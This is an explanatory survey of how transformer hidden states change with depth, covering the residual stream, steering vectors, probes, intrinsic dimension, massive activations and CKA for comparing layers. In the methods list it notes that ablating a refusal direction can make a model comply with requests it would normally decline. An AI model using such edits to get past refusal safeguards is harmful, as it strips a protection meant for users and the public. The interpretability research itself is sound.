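# How hidden representations change across transformer layers, and whether interventions transfer between layers

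## Layers, hidden states and directions

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

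The hidden state at a given layer is the vector a transformer holds for one token position after that layer. Researchers look for concepts in hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is false, and they edit hidden states to change what a model does. They must choose a layer for each reading or edit, and a vector that works at layer 12 may not work at layer 20. To compare models with different numbers of layers, people use relative depth, which is the layer index divided by the number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.5.

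### What a layer does

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions (in a language model, only earlier ones). The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The model adds both outputs to the hidden state it already had:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(0) is the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start. The MLP receives the hidden state with the attention output already added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, unrolls the equation to show that the hidden state at any layer equals h(0) plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added up to that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,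 Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream. The skip connection copies h(l) forward unchanged, so a layer can only add to the hidden state. To remove something, the layer has to add its negative.

The equation leaves out normalisation. Most modern models normalise the input to attention and to the MLP, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) note in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. The common version, RMSNorm, rescales the vector to a standard length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries first. Both then apply a learned scale to each coordinate. Normalisation changes only the copy of the running sum that attention or the MLP receives, not the running sum itself.

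A vector added to a hidden state has less effect on the next layer when the hidden state is long, because the vector makes up a smaller part of the rescaled input. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so a vector strong enough to work in an early layer can be too weak in a later one.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

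Some new architectures do not follow this scheme. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describe designs in which each part receives a learned, weighted mixture of all earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. These models have no fixed skip connection, so the arguments below would need to be rechecked for them.

### Same coordinates, different directions

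Every layer adds its output to the same sum, entry by entry, so all layers share one set of coordinates by construction.

There is an exact version of this. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper about shrinking models, show that one can rotate all hidden states by any orthogonal matrix Q and compensate in the weights, and the model's output does not change at all. But the skip connections force Q onto the output of every earlier layer, back to the token embedding, and onto every later layer, up to the unembedding. One can rotate the whole stack and leave the model's behaviour intact. One can't rotate layer 12 alone. (The proof covers models with RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights.)

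That freedom to rotate also means that the architecture gives no single coordinate a special role. In trained models, however, some coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Whether or not some coordinates stand out, all layers share the same coordinate system, so coordinate 17 at layer 5 is still coordinate 17 at layer 25.

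The direction that represents a concept can still change from one layer to the next. In a toy model with two coordinates, the hidden state of a plural noun might contain (1, 0) after layer 10, while that of a singular noun does not. If layer 11 responds to (1, 0) by adding (−1, 1), the sum is (0, 1). "Plural" is then exactly as easy to read as before, but along (0, 1) instead of (1, 0).

Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the hidden state unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also report that some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so these neurons subtract roughly what they respond to. This suggests that real models can delete information, but doesn't prove it.

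All layers share the same coordinates, but the direction the model uses for a given piece of content changes between layers. Wording in the literature can suggest that the coordinates themselves change. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, say that an older method for reading middle layers assumes "the same coordinates in all layers", and that their own method corrects for changes between layers.

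### Directions, and the tools that find or use them

A direction is a unit vector in the space of hidden states that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. They use the dot product of a hidden state with the direction to measure how strongly the concept is present. The assumption that a given concept has such a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Linear probes and steering along single directions often work, but researchers have found features that cannot be represented in one dimension.

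Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the toy model, the "plural" directions before and after layer 11 have cosine similarity 0. Random vectors in high dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0; for two vectors of 4,096 numbers, its absolute value is typically about 0.016. A similarity of 0.3 between directions from two layers is therefore far above chance, but the directions are still far from identical.

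The remaining methods are easiest to understand through a single behaviour. Refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request, is the survey's worked example for several of them.

- A difference-in-means direction is the mean hidden state on examples with a property minus the mean on examples without it. Average the layer-14 hidden states over requests that the model refuses, subtract the average over requests that it answers, and the result is a refusal direction for layer 14.
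- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from hidden states. A refusal probe computes w·h + b from the hidden state h at the end of a request and predicts "will refuse" if the result is above zero.
- A steering vector is a vector that one adds to hidden states during a run, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. With the refusal direction added, a model may decline to give a pancake recipe.
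- Ablation removes a component. For a unit direction d, h becomes h − (h·d)d, which leaves nothing along d. With the refusal direction ablated, a model may comply with requests it would normally turn down.
- Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another. Copy the hidden state of "France" from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.
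- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to write each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. Its training objective penalises reconstruction error and, in the standard version, the total size of the coefficients. Out of tens of thousands of dictionary directions, one might be active mainly on refusals.

A probe's weight vector w is also a direction, but it often doesn't match the difference in means from the same data. Both methods pick up whatever separates the two sets of examples. If all the refused requests happen to be longer than the accepted ones, the "refusal direction" may partly represent length.

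### How a vector added at one layer arrives at another

Adding a small vector v to the hidden state at layer l changes the hidden state at a later layer m in two ways. The skip connections carry v forward unchanged. The layers in between also receive a slightly different input, so their outputs change, and those changes are added to the hidden state.

The layer-to-layer Jacobian J collects both effects. It is the matrix of first-order effects of h(l) on h(m), written ∂h(m)/∂h(l), and for small v the change at layer m is roughly Jv. For one layer J is I + A, where the identity matrix I is the skip connection and A describes how the layer's own output responds. For several layers one multiplies, as *ROCKET* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, writes out. With two layers in between:

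J = (I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

So after two layers, v becomes the sum of v, each layer's response to v, and the later layer's response to the earlier layer's response. In the toy model, layer 11 responds to v = (1, 0) with (−1, 1), so Jv = (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) before layer 11 therefore has the same result as adding (0, 1) after it, and a different result from adding (1, 0) after it.

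In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, a preprint that nobody has yet replicated, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for three models. To measure how much of J is plain copying, they divided the overall size of J − I, the part that the layer contributes, by the size of J. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio fell from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. Early layers change a typical small vector heavily, while in late layers the copied part dominates. Directions should therefore change less between late layers than between early ones, though these figures average over all possible directions, and the ones a model uses for concepts may not be typical.

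Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians across all the model's layers. The combined matrix stretches a few directions far more than the rest, and its output has an effective dimension of 6.7 out of 4,096 by an entropy-based measure. In the linear approximation, unrelated small changes at the bottom of the model therefore produce changes at the top that lie mostly in the same few directions.

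J also depends on the prompt, because attention and the MLP are nonlinear, and attention carries part of the effect to later token positions. A single matrix for all prompts therefore has to be some kind of average, such as the one Gurnee and colleagues build to read middle layers.

Jv describes only the effect of small changes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses large ones. Adding αv at layer l makes the last hidden state h(l) + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of all the later layers' outputs in the steered run. Because each layer normalises its input, R(α) stays below a fixed bound however large α gets. As α grows, αv therefore dominates the sum, and the last hidden state points more and more along v, regardless of J. A steering vector strong enough to change behaviour may lie anywhere between these two regimes.

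Jv may not resemble the steering vector found directly at layer m. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning at different layers and got similar performance from them. But a few layers after an early vector was added, the shift it caused was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained there. The early vector worked without turning into the later one, so J may not convert a steering vector from one layer into the vector that training would find at another.

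### Readable, used, steerable

When somebody says that a model "represents" a concept at layer 20, they may mean that the information is readable there, so a probe can recover it from hidden states it was not trained on. They may also mean that the model uses the information there, so removing or swapping it changes the output, or that the concept is steerable there, so adding a vector changes behaviour in the intended way. People often conflate these meanings, but the best layer for one is not necessarily the best for another.

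Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. A vision transformer processes patches of an image the way a language model processes tokens. In the middle layers, probes on the patch of a single shape could not recover the total count with any precision, but copying that patch's hidden state from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one made the model answer "two". In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their hidden states had no effect, because the model no longer took the count from those patches.

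These results come from one small model tested on synthetic images, and the patching used 20 image pairs. Patching swaps the whole hidden state, so the middle-layer result shows that something in that state affects the answer, but not that the count does. In runs with three or four shapes, patching single shapes moved the answer towards the right count but never all the way to it.

Language models show similar gaps. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that tells true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and split it into SAE features. It ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features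 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. So the probe relied partly on features that had little effect on the model's output.

Being able to read a property from a model's hidden states does not mean that the property can be used to steer the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered whether a statement was true with perfect accuracy, but adding the probe's direction at strengths of up to 8.6% of the typical hidden-state length had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. Stronger additions could still have an effect. Some papers define these terms differently. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), for example, treats steerability as the test of whether a model uses a signal, which merges the question of whether the model uses the signal with the question of whether the signal can steer it.

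A vector can steer a model without matching anything the model normally does. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once, or produce the behaviour through an unintended pathway. They also caution that if an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use the ablated information and have another copy of it elsewhere.

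## Measuring the shape of hidden states at each depth

To describe the geometry of a layer, researchers run a model on a set of texts, collect the hidden states at that layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. They compute a number from X, such as the average length of its rows, and repeat this at every layer to get a depth profile. Some researchers fill X with the hidden states of every token in one prompt, some use only the last token of many prompts, and some average the hidden states of each prompt into one vector. Partly because of this choice, some find that hidden states spread out most in the middle layers, while others find that they collapse almost to a line there.

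### Length

The length (or norm) of a hidden state is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …). Adding a given vector has less effect on a longer hidden state, so people often scale a steering vector to the typical hidden-state length at the layer where they add it.

Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because of the direction in which layers write. If Δ is everything that a layer adds, then

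‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2h·Δ

When Δ is at right angles to h, the last term is zero and the length can only increase. A layer can shorten a hidden state only if Δ points partly in the opposite direction to h. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured this angle in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found Δ nearly at right angles to h at every depth. The additions also got longer with depth, most sharply in the last layers, where they grew up to tenfold. Length should therefore grow slowly at first and fast at the end. In a made-up example with every addition at right angles to h, ten additions of length 1 take a hidden state from length 1 to about 3.3, and one more addition of length 10 takes it to about 10.5.

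The median length of a prompt's hidden states is safer to use than the mean, which can mislead badly because in the middle layers of many models the first token's hidden state is hundreds or thousands of times longer than the rest. The measured length also depends on where in the layer one records the vector. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) uses hidden states recorded just after each layer's first normalisation, which rescales them, so their lengths don't show the growth of the residual stream.

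### Anisotropy

Hidden states are anisotropic if they favour some directions over others. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, give two ways to measure this. One is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the N rows:

average cosine = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over i < j

The other uses the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of X. The square of σ₁ is the total squared length of the rows along the one direction that captures most of it, and the anisotropy is that direction's share:

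anisotropy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A share near 1 means that all the rows lie close to a single line. If the rows are spread equally over r directions, the share is 1/r.

Razzhigaev and colleagues subtract the mean row from X before computing the singular values. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use the same formula without subtracting the mean, and the two versions can give opposite answers. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a random vector of length 1, spread evenly over 100 other directions. The average cosine and the top direction's share in the raw matrix are then both about 0.99, but subtracting the mean reduces the share to about 0.01. The raw version and the average cosine detect an offset shared by all hidden states, while the centred version measures whether the hidden states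 differ mainly along one line. A report of "high anisotropy" is therefore ambiguous unless it says whether the data were centred.

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured anisotropy on English Wikipedia text. In decoders, the kind of transformer that generates text, anisotropy followed a bell-shaped profile and was highest in the middle layers. The decoders included GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. Encoders such as BERT, in which each token can attend to tokens on both sides, had much flatter profiles. The bell shape developed during training. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, anisotropy rose over successive checkpoints and then levelled off.

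### Effective rank and entropy

The top direction's share ignores how the remaining variance is distributed. A fuller measure takes the share of every direction, pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), and computes the entropy

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

If k directions have equal shares, H is ln k, so e^H works as a count of the directions in use. Many people call this count the effective rank, though some definitions use σⱼ in place of σⱼ². The participation ratio, 1 / Σ pⱼ², is a related count that also equals k in this case.

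Both counts can miss a lot of structure when one direction dominates. Suppose one direction has 90% of the total and another 100 directions share the remaining 10% equally. Then e^H is about 2.2 and the participation ratio about 1.2, even though the hidden states vary along 101 directions. The shares depend on squared length, so a few very long rows can largely determine the result. Neither count can exceed the number of rows, so a prompt of 20 tokens can't have an effective rank above 20.

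Lombardo and colleagues found that the effective rank of hidden states, averaged over 16 million tokens of mixed text, rose through roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stayed about level through the middle, except in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it dipped by about 80 dimensions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the entropy of a prompt's hidden states collapsed in the middle layers and recovered near the output, a pattern called a compression valley. The difference between these results is probably not mainly due to the choice of models, though the two groups used mostly different ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the collapse to one token's hidden state having a very large norm.

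### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is the number of coordinates needed, at least locally, to tell them apart. For example, a thin wire bent into a three-dimensional spiral can have an effective rank close to 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

The usual estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and its second-nearest neighbour (r₂). Assume that the points near a given point lie evenly on a surface of dimension d. Given r₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the first neighbour lies within r₂/x of the centre is 1/x^d. For the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ this gives

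P(μ > x) = x^(−d), with density d·μ^(−d−1)

The density of the points has dropped out, which is why the method works on data with crowded and sparse regions, as long as the density changes little between a point and its second neighbour. For N points, the log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Setting its derivative N/d − Σ ln μᵢ to zero gives

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

The estimate is therefore one divided by the average of ln μ. If the average is 0.1, the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first, and the estimated dimension is 10. High estimates depend on small differences in distance. For an estimate of 30, the average is 0.033, so the second neighbour is typically only about 3% further away.

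Noise usually raises the estimate, because it spreads in all directions and dominates at the smallest distances. To measure at larger distances, Valeriani and colleagues repeat the estimate on random halves, quarters and eighths of the data, in which neighbours are further apart, and look for a range where the result stops changing. They also found that the assumption of even density held, on average, out to the sixth neighbour. A newer estimator, GRIDE, keeps all the data and compares the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours for increasing k. An older maximum-likelihood estimator averages log ratios over several neighbours. With two neighbours and a harmonic mean over the points, it reduces to the formula above.

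Exact duplicates break the method because r₁ is then zero. In a dataset of last tokens, this happens at layer 0, where any two prompts that end in the same token have the same hidden state. Averaging over tokens also changes the result. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging over positions in an image network lowered the dimension but kept the shape of the profile.

Adding the same vector to every hidden state does not change the distances between them, and scaling them all by the same factor does not change the ratios of those distances. The common offset that raises the average cosine to 0.99 in the example above therefore has no effect on TwoNN, so a layer can have both very high anisotropy and a high intrinsic dimension.

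### Expansion, then contraction

Valeriani and colleagues applied TwoNN to ESM-2 models, which fill in missing amino acids in proteins, and iGPT models, which predict images pixel by pixel. In ESM-2, the dimension rose to a peak within the first third of the layers, fell to a long plateau, and climbed again near the output to roughly its value at the input. The peak grew with model size, from about 20 in the model with 35 million parameters to 25 at 650 million and 32 at 3 billion. The plateau stayed between 5 and 7 in all three models, although their hidden states have from 480 to 2,560 coordinates. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports the same early expansion and later contraction in protein models, using a different measure of dimension.

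The iGPT models peaked at about 25, 28 and 32. The two larger models then fell to a minimum of about 22 at a relative depth between 0.3 and 0.4, and rose to a second, lower peak near the end. So the expansion is similar for proteins and images, but the contraction is far deeper for proteins.

The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). It used GRIDE on the last token of 20-token text snippets, in samples of 10,000, for five models with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates each. The estimated dimension was in the tens throughout. In Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, a high-dimensional phase started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak towards the end, which was usually lower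 than the first, but in OLMo it was as high.

Two controls suggest that the peak is related to language processing. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the texts, the dimension stayed low at all layers. In Pythia, the peak was absent before training and grew during it. They also found that models whose peak starts earlier predict text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and average next-token surprisal). But the correlation comes from 15 points, from five models on three text collections, so the points are far from independent, and OPT's unusually late peak may account for much of it.

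Cheng and colleagues disagree with Valeriani and colleagues about the role of the dimension peak. Valeriani and colleagues found that hidden states group best by meaning (protein superfamily or image class) after the peak, where the dimension is low. In an early look at Llama-2-70B, they found three peaks, and sentences grouped best by sentiment at the first dip, at a relative depth of 0.3. Cheng and colleagues found that classifiers for syntax and meaning reach their full accuracy inside the peak and mostly keep it afterwards. They point to differences in method. They used last tokens and trained classifiers, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and checked whether nearest neighbours had the same label. A trained classifier can pick out one relevant direction among many, but nearest neighbours depend on all of them, so extra dimensions hurt the nearest-neighbour test more.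 The two findings are therefore compatible, though nobody seems to have run both tests on the same hidden states.

All of these language models came out in 2024 or earlier. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) extended the measurements to 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions, again at the last token and with three estimators. The dimension rose, peaked and fell, most clearly in the output of the MLP. The changes were more gradual in the residual stream, as one would expect of a running sum. In most models, the peak came close to the layer where a confident answer first became readable, and larger models tended to reach the peak earlier.

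Researchers also disagree about how the dimension changes during training. Cheng and colleagues found that it grew at every layer of Pythia-6.9B, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average over layers rose and then fell in several Bloom models, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama. In ESM-2 the peak formed first and the plateau fell later, so an average over layers can combine increases at some layers with decreases at others.

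### How one long vector makes middle layers look compressed

In many language models, a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states are a thousand to a million times the typical size. Researchers call these values massive activations. They usually occur on the first token, which is often a start-of-text marker, and sometimes on delimiters. In the same layers, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, although it has no meaningful content. This is called an attention sink.

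Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that massive activations produce low entropy whatever the other tokens are doing. Take X to be the hidden states of one prompt, with x₀ the first token's. Let M be the squared length of x₀ and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The top singular value satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens line up with x₀. The proof takes one step. σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the rows have along any one direction, so it must be at least as large as the total along x₀, and that total is M + αR. If c = M/R, the top direction's share is therefore at least (c + α)/(c + 1).

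Suppose a prompt has 1,000 ordinary tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 100. Then M is 10,000, R is 1,000 and c is 10. Even if every other token is orthogonal to the first, the top direction's share is at least about 0.91. By a companion bound on the entropy, the effective rank is at most about 2.5, even if the 1,000 ordinary tokens all point in different directions.

The measurements fit the proof closely. Across six models, including Pythia, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B, the first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically in layers 0 to 5, and the entropy fell at the same layer. The changes in length and entropy had a correlation of −0.9. In each model, they happened at the same layer regardless of the text. In Pythia 410M, the theoretical bounds nearly matched the measured values throughout the compressed layers.

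Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also intervened on LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The norm of that token's hidden state then stayed at no more than twice that of the other tokens, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up in several stages, and the compression disappears completely only when all of them are removed.

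They conclude from this that the middle layers compress information, keeping the broad context and discarding redundancies, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same marker, that marker's hidden state is the same for every text and contains no information about any of them. If the marker's row dominates the matrix of hidden states, the matrix has low entropy whether or not the other rows have lost information. Cheng and colleagues measured only last tokens and found the highest dimension in many of the same layers, in two of the same model families.

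Two preprints from 2026 qualify the account further. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer, instead of accumulating over several, and then keep a stable direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changing a model's normalisation can suppress massive activations while attention sinks remain. So attention sinks don't require massive activations, even though both disappeared in the LLaMA3 experiment. Neither result affects the link between massive activations and low entropy, which follows from arithmetic.

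Anyone who sees compression in the middle layers can check for this effect:

- Plot hidden-state length against token position. If the other tokens are about equally long, the first one dominates once the square of its relative length exceeds their number. With 1,000 tokens, that takes a ratio of about 32.
- Leave out the first token and any other token of extreme length, and compute the measure again. If the valley disappears, it was not about the text.
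- Scale every row to length 1 first, so that each token counts equally. Subtracting the mean is not enough, because the long row stays long.
- For datasets of last tokens, look at single coordinates. If a few are huge but nearly constant, subtracting the mean removes them. If they are huge and also vary, they decide which points are neighbours, and it's worth repeating the estimate without them.

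The bell-shaped curve of anisotropy across decoder layers needs the same check. Anisotropy is highest in the layers where massive activations are present, and Razzhigaev and colleagues do not describe removing first tokens. Some or all of this shape may come from a few very long vectors.

### Newer accounts of what changes with depth

Three preprints from 2026 go beyond counting dimensions, and nobody has yet replicated any of them.

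To find the part of the hidden state that matters for the next token, Lombardo and colleagues trained a linear map at each layer that converts the hidden state into a form the unembedding can use. They then took the directions on which the map acts most strongly. The overlap between these directions at neighbouring layers rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. These percentages are averages over eight models, with standard deviations of 7 to 12 percentage points. The search procedure places one boundary in each half of the model, so it would produce three phases for any pattern of overlap. The evidence for three phases is that simple single-peaked curves fit the overlap patterns well.

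*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) splits the hidden states of 18 models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, into four orthogonal parts. The first is the component along the prediction direction, which is the unembedding row of the token the model ends up choosing. The second and third are the components along two sets of directions in which the remaining hidden states differ most between prompts, and the fourth is everything else. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the first three parts together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, no matter how wide the model was. Disturbing the second part changed the output immediately, while disturbing the third changed it only some tokens later. The fourth part is large and has little variance in any one direction, but the models also depended on it.

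The small size is partly a product of the method, which limits each high-variance set to 12 directions and so limits the three parts to a total of 25. Guda also found that the prediction direction is nearly at right angles to the main directions of variance. The measures above, such as anisotropy and effective rank, therefore mostly reflect directions other than the one that decides the next token. A layer's overall shape can change a great deal while its prediction stays the same, and its prediction can change while its shape stays much the same.

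*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) treats a prompt's hidden states at successive layers as points on a path. The length of the path is the sum of its steps, Σ ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖, and the curvature at a layer is the angle between one step and the next. In GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning prompts had a mean curvature of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees), compared with 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for small variations of a phrase, such as "cat" and "a small cat". Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects how much computation a task takes.

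The evidence for this is weak. The reasoning prompts are also much longer than the phrases, and the paths are averages over all tokens, including the first, so prompt length and massive activations could both affect the result. With only 30 prompts of each kind, it is hard to separate these explanations. One figure caption, for a different result in the same paper, refers to "mock data". If the last layers make additions up to ten times longer, as Lombardo and colleagues found, then total path length mostly measures those layers.

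### Where the phase boundaries fall

Several of these accounts divide a model into an early, a middle and a late phase. The table gives the boundaries as relative depth.

| Account | What changes | Early boundary | Late boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | first token's length, entropy, attention | from the first layer to 0.20, depending on the model | 0.85 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | directions that matter for the next token | 0.20 on average | 0.79 on average |
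| Pandey and colleagues | similarity between neighbouring layers | 0.25, with no fitting described | 0.75, with no fitting described |
| Cheng and colleagues | intrinsic dimension | about 0.2 (OPT: 0.53) | about 0.6 (OPT: 0.72) |
| Valeriani and colleagues, ESM-2 | intrinsic dimension | peak ends at about 0.33 | final rise near the output |

Studies often find a change about a fifth of the way through the layers and a difference between the middle layers and the last 15 to 25%, but they agree only loosely on the boundaries. Pandey and colleagues simply divide their models into a first quarter, middle half and last quarter. In LLaMA3 8B, the massive activations that mark the early boundary for Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues arise in the first layer, while Cheng and colleagues place the start of the high-dimensional phase at layer 6 or 7. These are different events that happen to fall near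 each other in some models. Cheng and colleagues also find a boundary at about 0.6 of the depth, in the middle of what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues and Lombardo and colleagues treat as one phase. OPT's high-dimensional phase starts only a little before the other models' high-dimensional phase ends.

Relative depth may be the wrong scale for some phase boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues found that as models get deeper, the first and last phases keep a nearly constant number of layers, and most of the extra layers fall in the middle phase. In the Qwen2.5 models, the last phase did not grow with depth. If the last phase always took eight layers, it would begin at a relative depth of 0.75 in a 32-layer model and 0.88 in a 64-layer model. Counting back from the last layer may therefore be a better way than relative depth to match layers near the output across models of different depths.

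## Comparing one layer with another

Rotating every hidden state at a layer in the same way leaves their lengths, anisotropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension unchanged. Two layers can therefore match on all of these measures and still represent a concept along different directions. Finding out whether a direction might work at both layers requires comparing the layers directly.

Some researchers compute a similarity score from the hidden states at two layers. Others train SAEs at both layers and match the features. A third approach is to delete, swap or repeat layers and measure how much worse the model performs. These methods can give different results because similarity scores mostly reflect the directions with the most variance, feature matching compares directions one at a time, and swapping layers only tests whether the model's output stays acceptable.

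### Centred kernel alignment

Let X hold the hidden states at one layer, with one row per input, and let Y hold the hidden states at another layer for the same inputs. Subtract the mean row from each. The matrix XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, so it records which inputs lie close together at that layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing layers by the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. This is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. In its linear form it equals

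CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Rotation doesn't affect CKA. If Y = XQ for an orthogonal matrix Q, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and the score is exactly 1. But a direction d at the first layer becomes Qᵀd at the second, and the cosine similarity between the two can be anything from −1 to 1. In the toy model where "plural" moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), CKA is 1 even though the two directions are at right angles. A high CKA score therefore doesn't justify reusing a direction at another layer.

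Kornblith and colleagues ignored rotation because they wanted to compare separately trained networks, which have no common coordinates. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in the other copies. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 45.4% with linear regression and at most 15.1% with several older measures based on canonical correlations. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well and CKA had little or no advantage. But the layers of a single transformer do share coordinates, so ignoring rotation there discards the information needed to reuse a direction in another layer.

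The score also depends mostly on the largest directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA compares every principal direction of X with every principal direction of Y and weights each pair by the product of their variances. If a concept such as refusal accounts for 1% of the variance at both layers, its weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A direction with half the variance at both layers has a weight of 0.25, 2,500 times as much. Refusal could therefore move to a completely new direction with hardly any effect on the score.

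With too few inputs, CKA is high for any pair of layers. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers, with N rows (inputs) and p columns (coordinates). The score should be near 0, but it is roughly p/(p + N). With 4,096 coordinates, it is 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this bias and a corrected score. The corrected score should be used unless inputs far outnumber coordinates.

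The bias may explain a result in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), which compares English sentences with their Italian translations at each depth of DeepSeek-V3. CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours all peaked in the same central layers. But when the inputs were the last 20 tokens' hidden states joined end to end, which multiplies the number of coordinates by 20, CKA was also very high in the first layers, where the other two measures showed little similarity.

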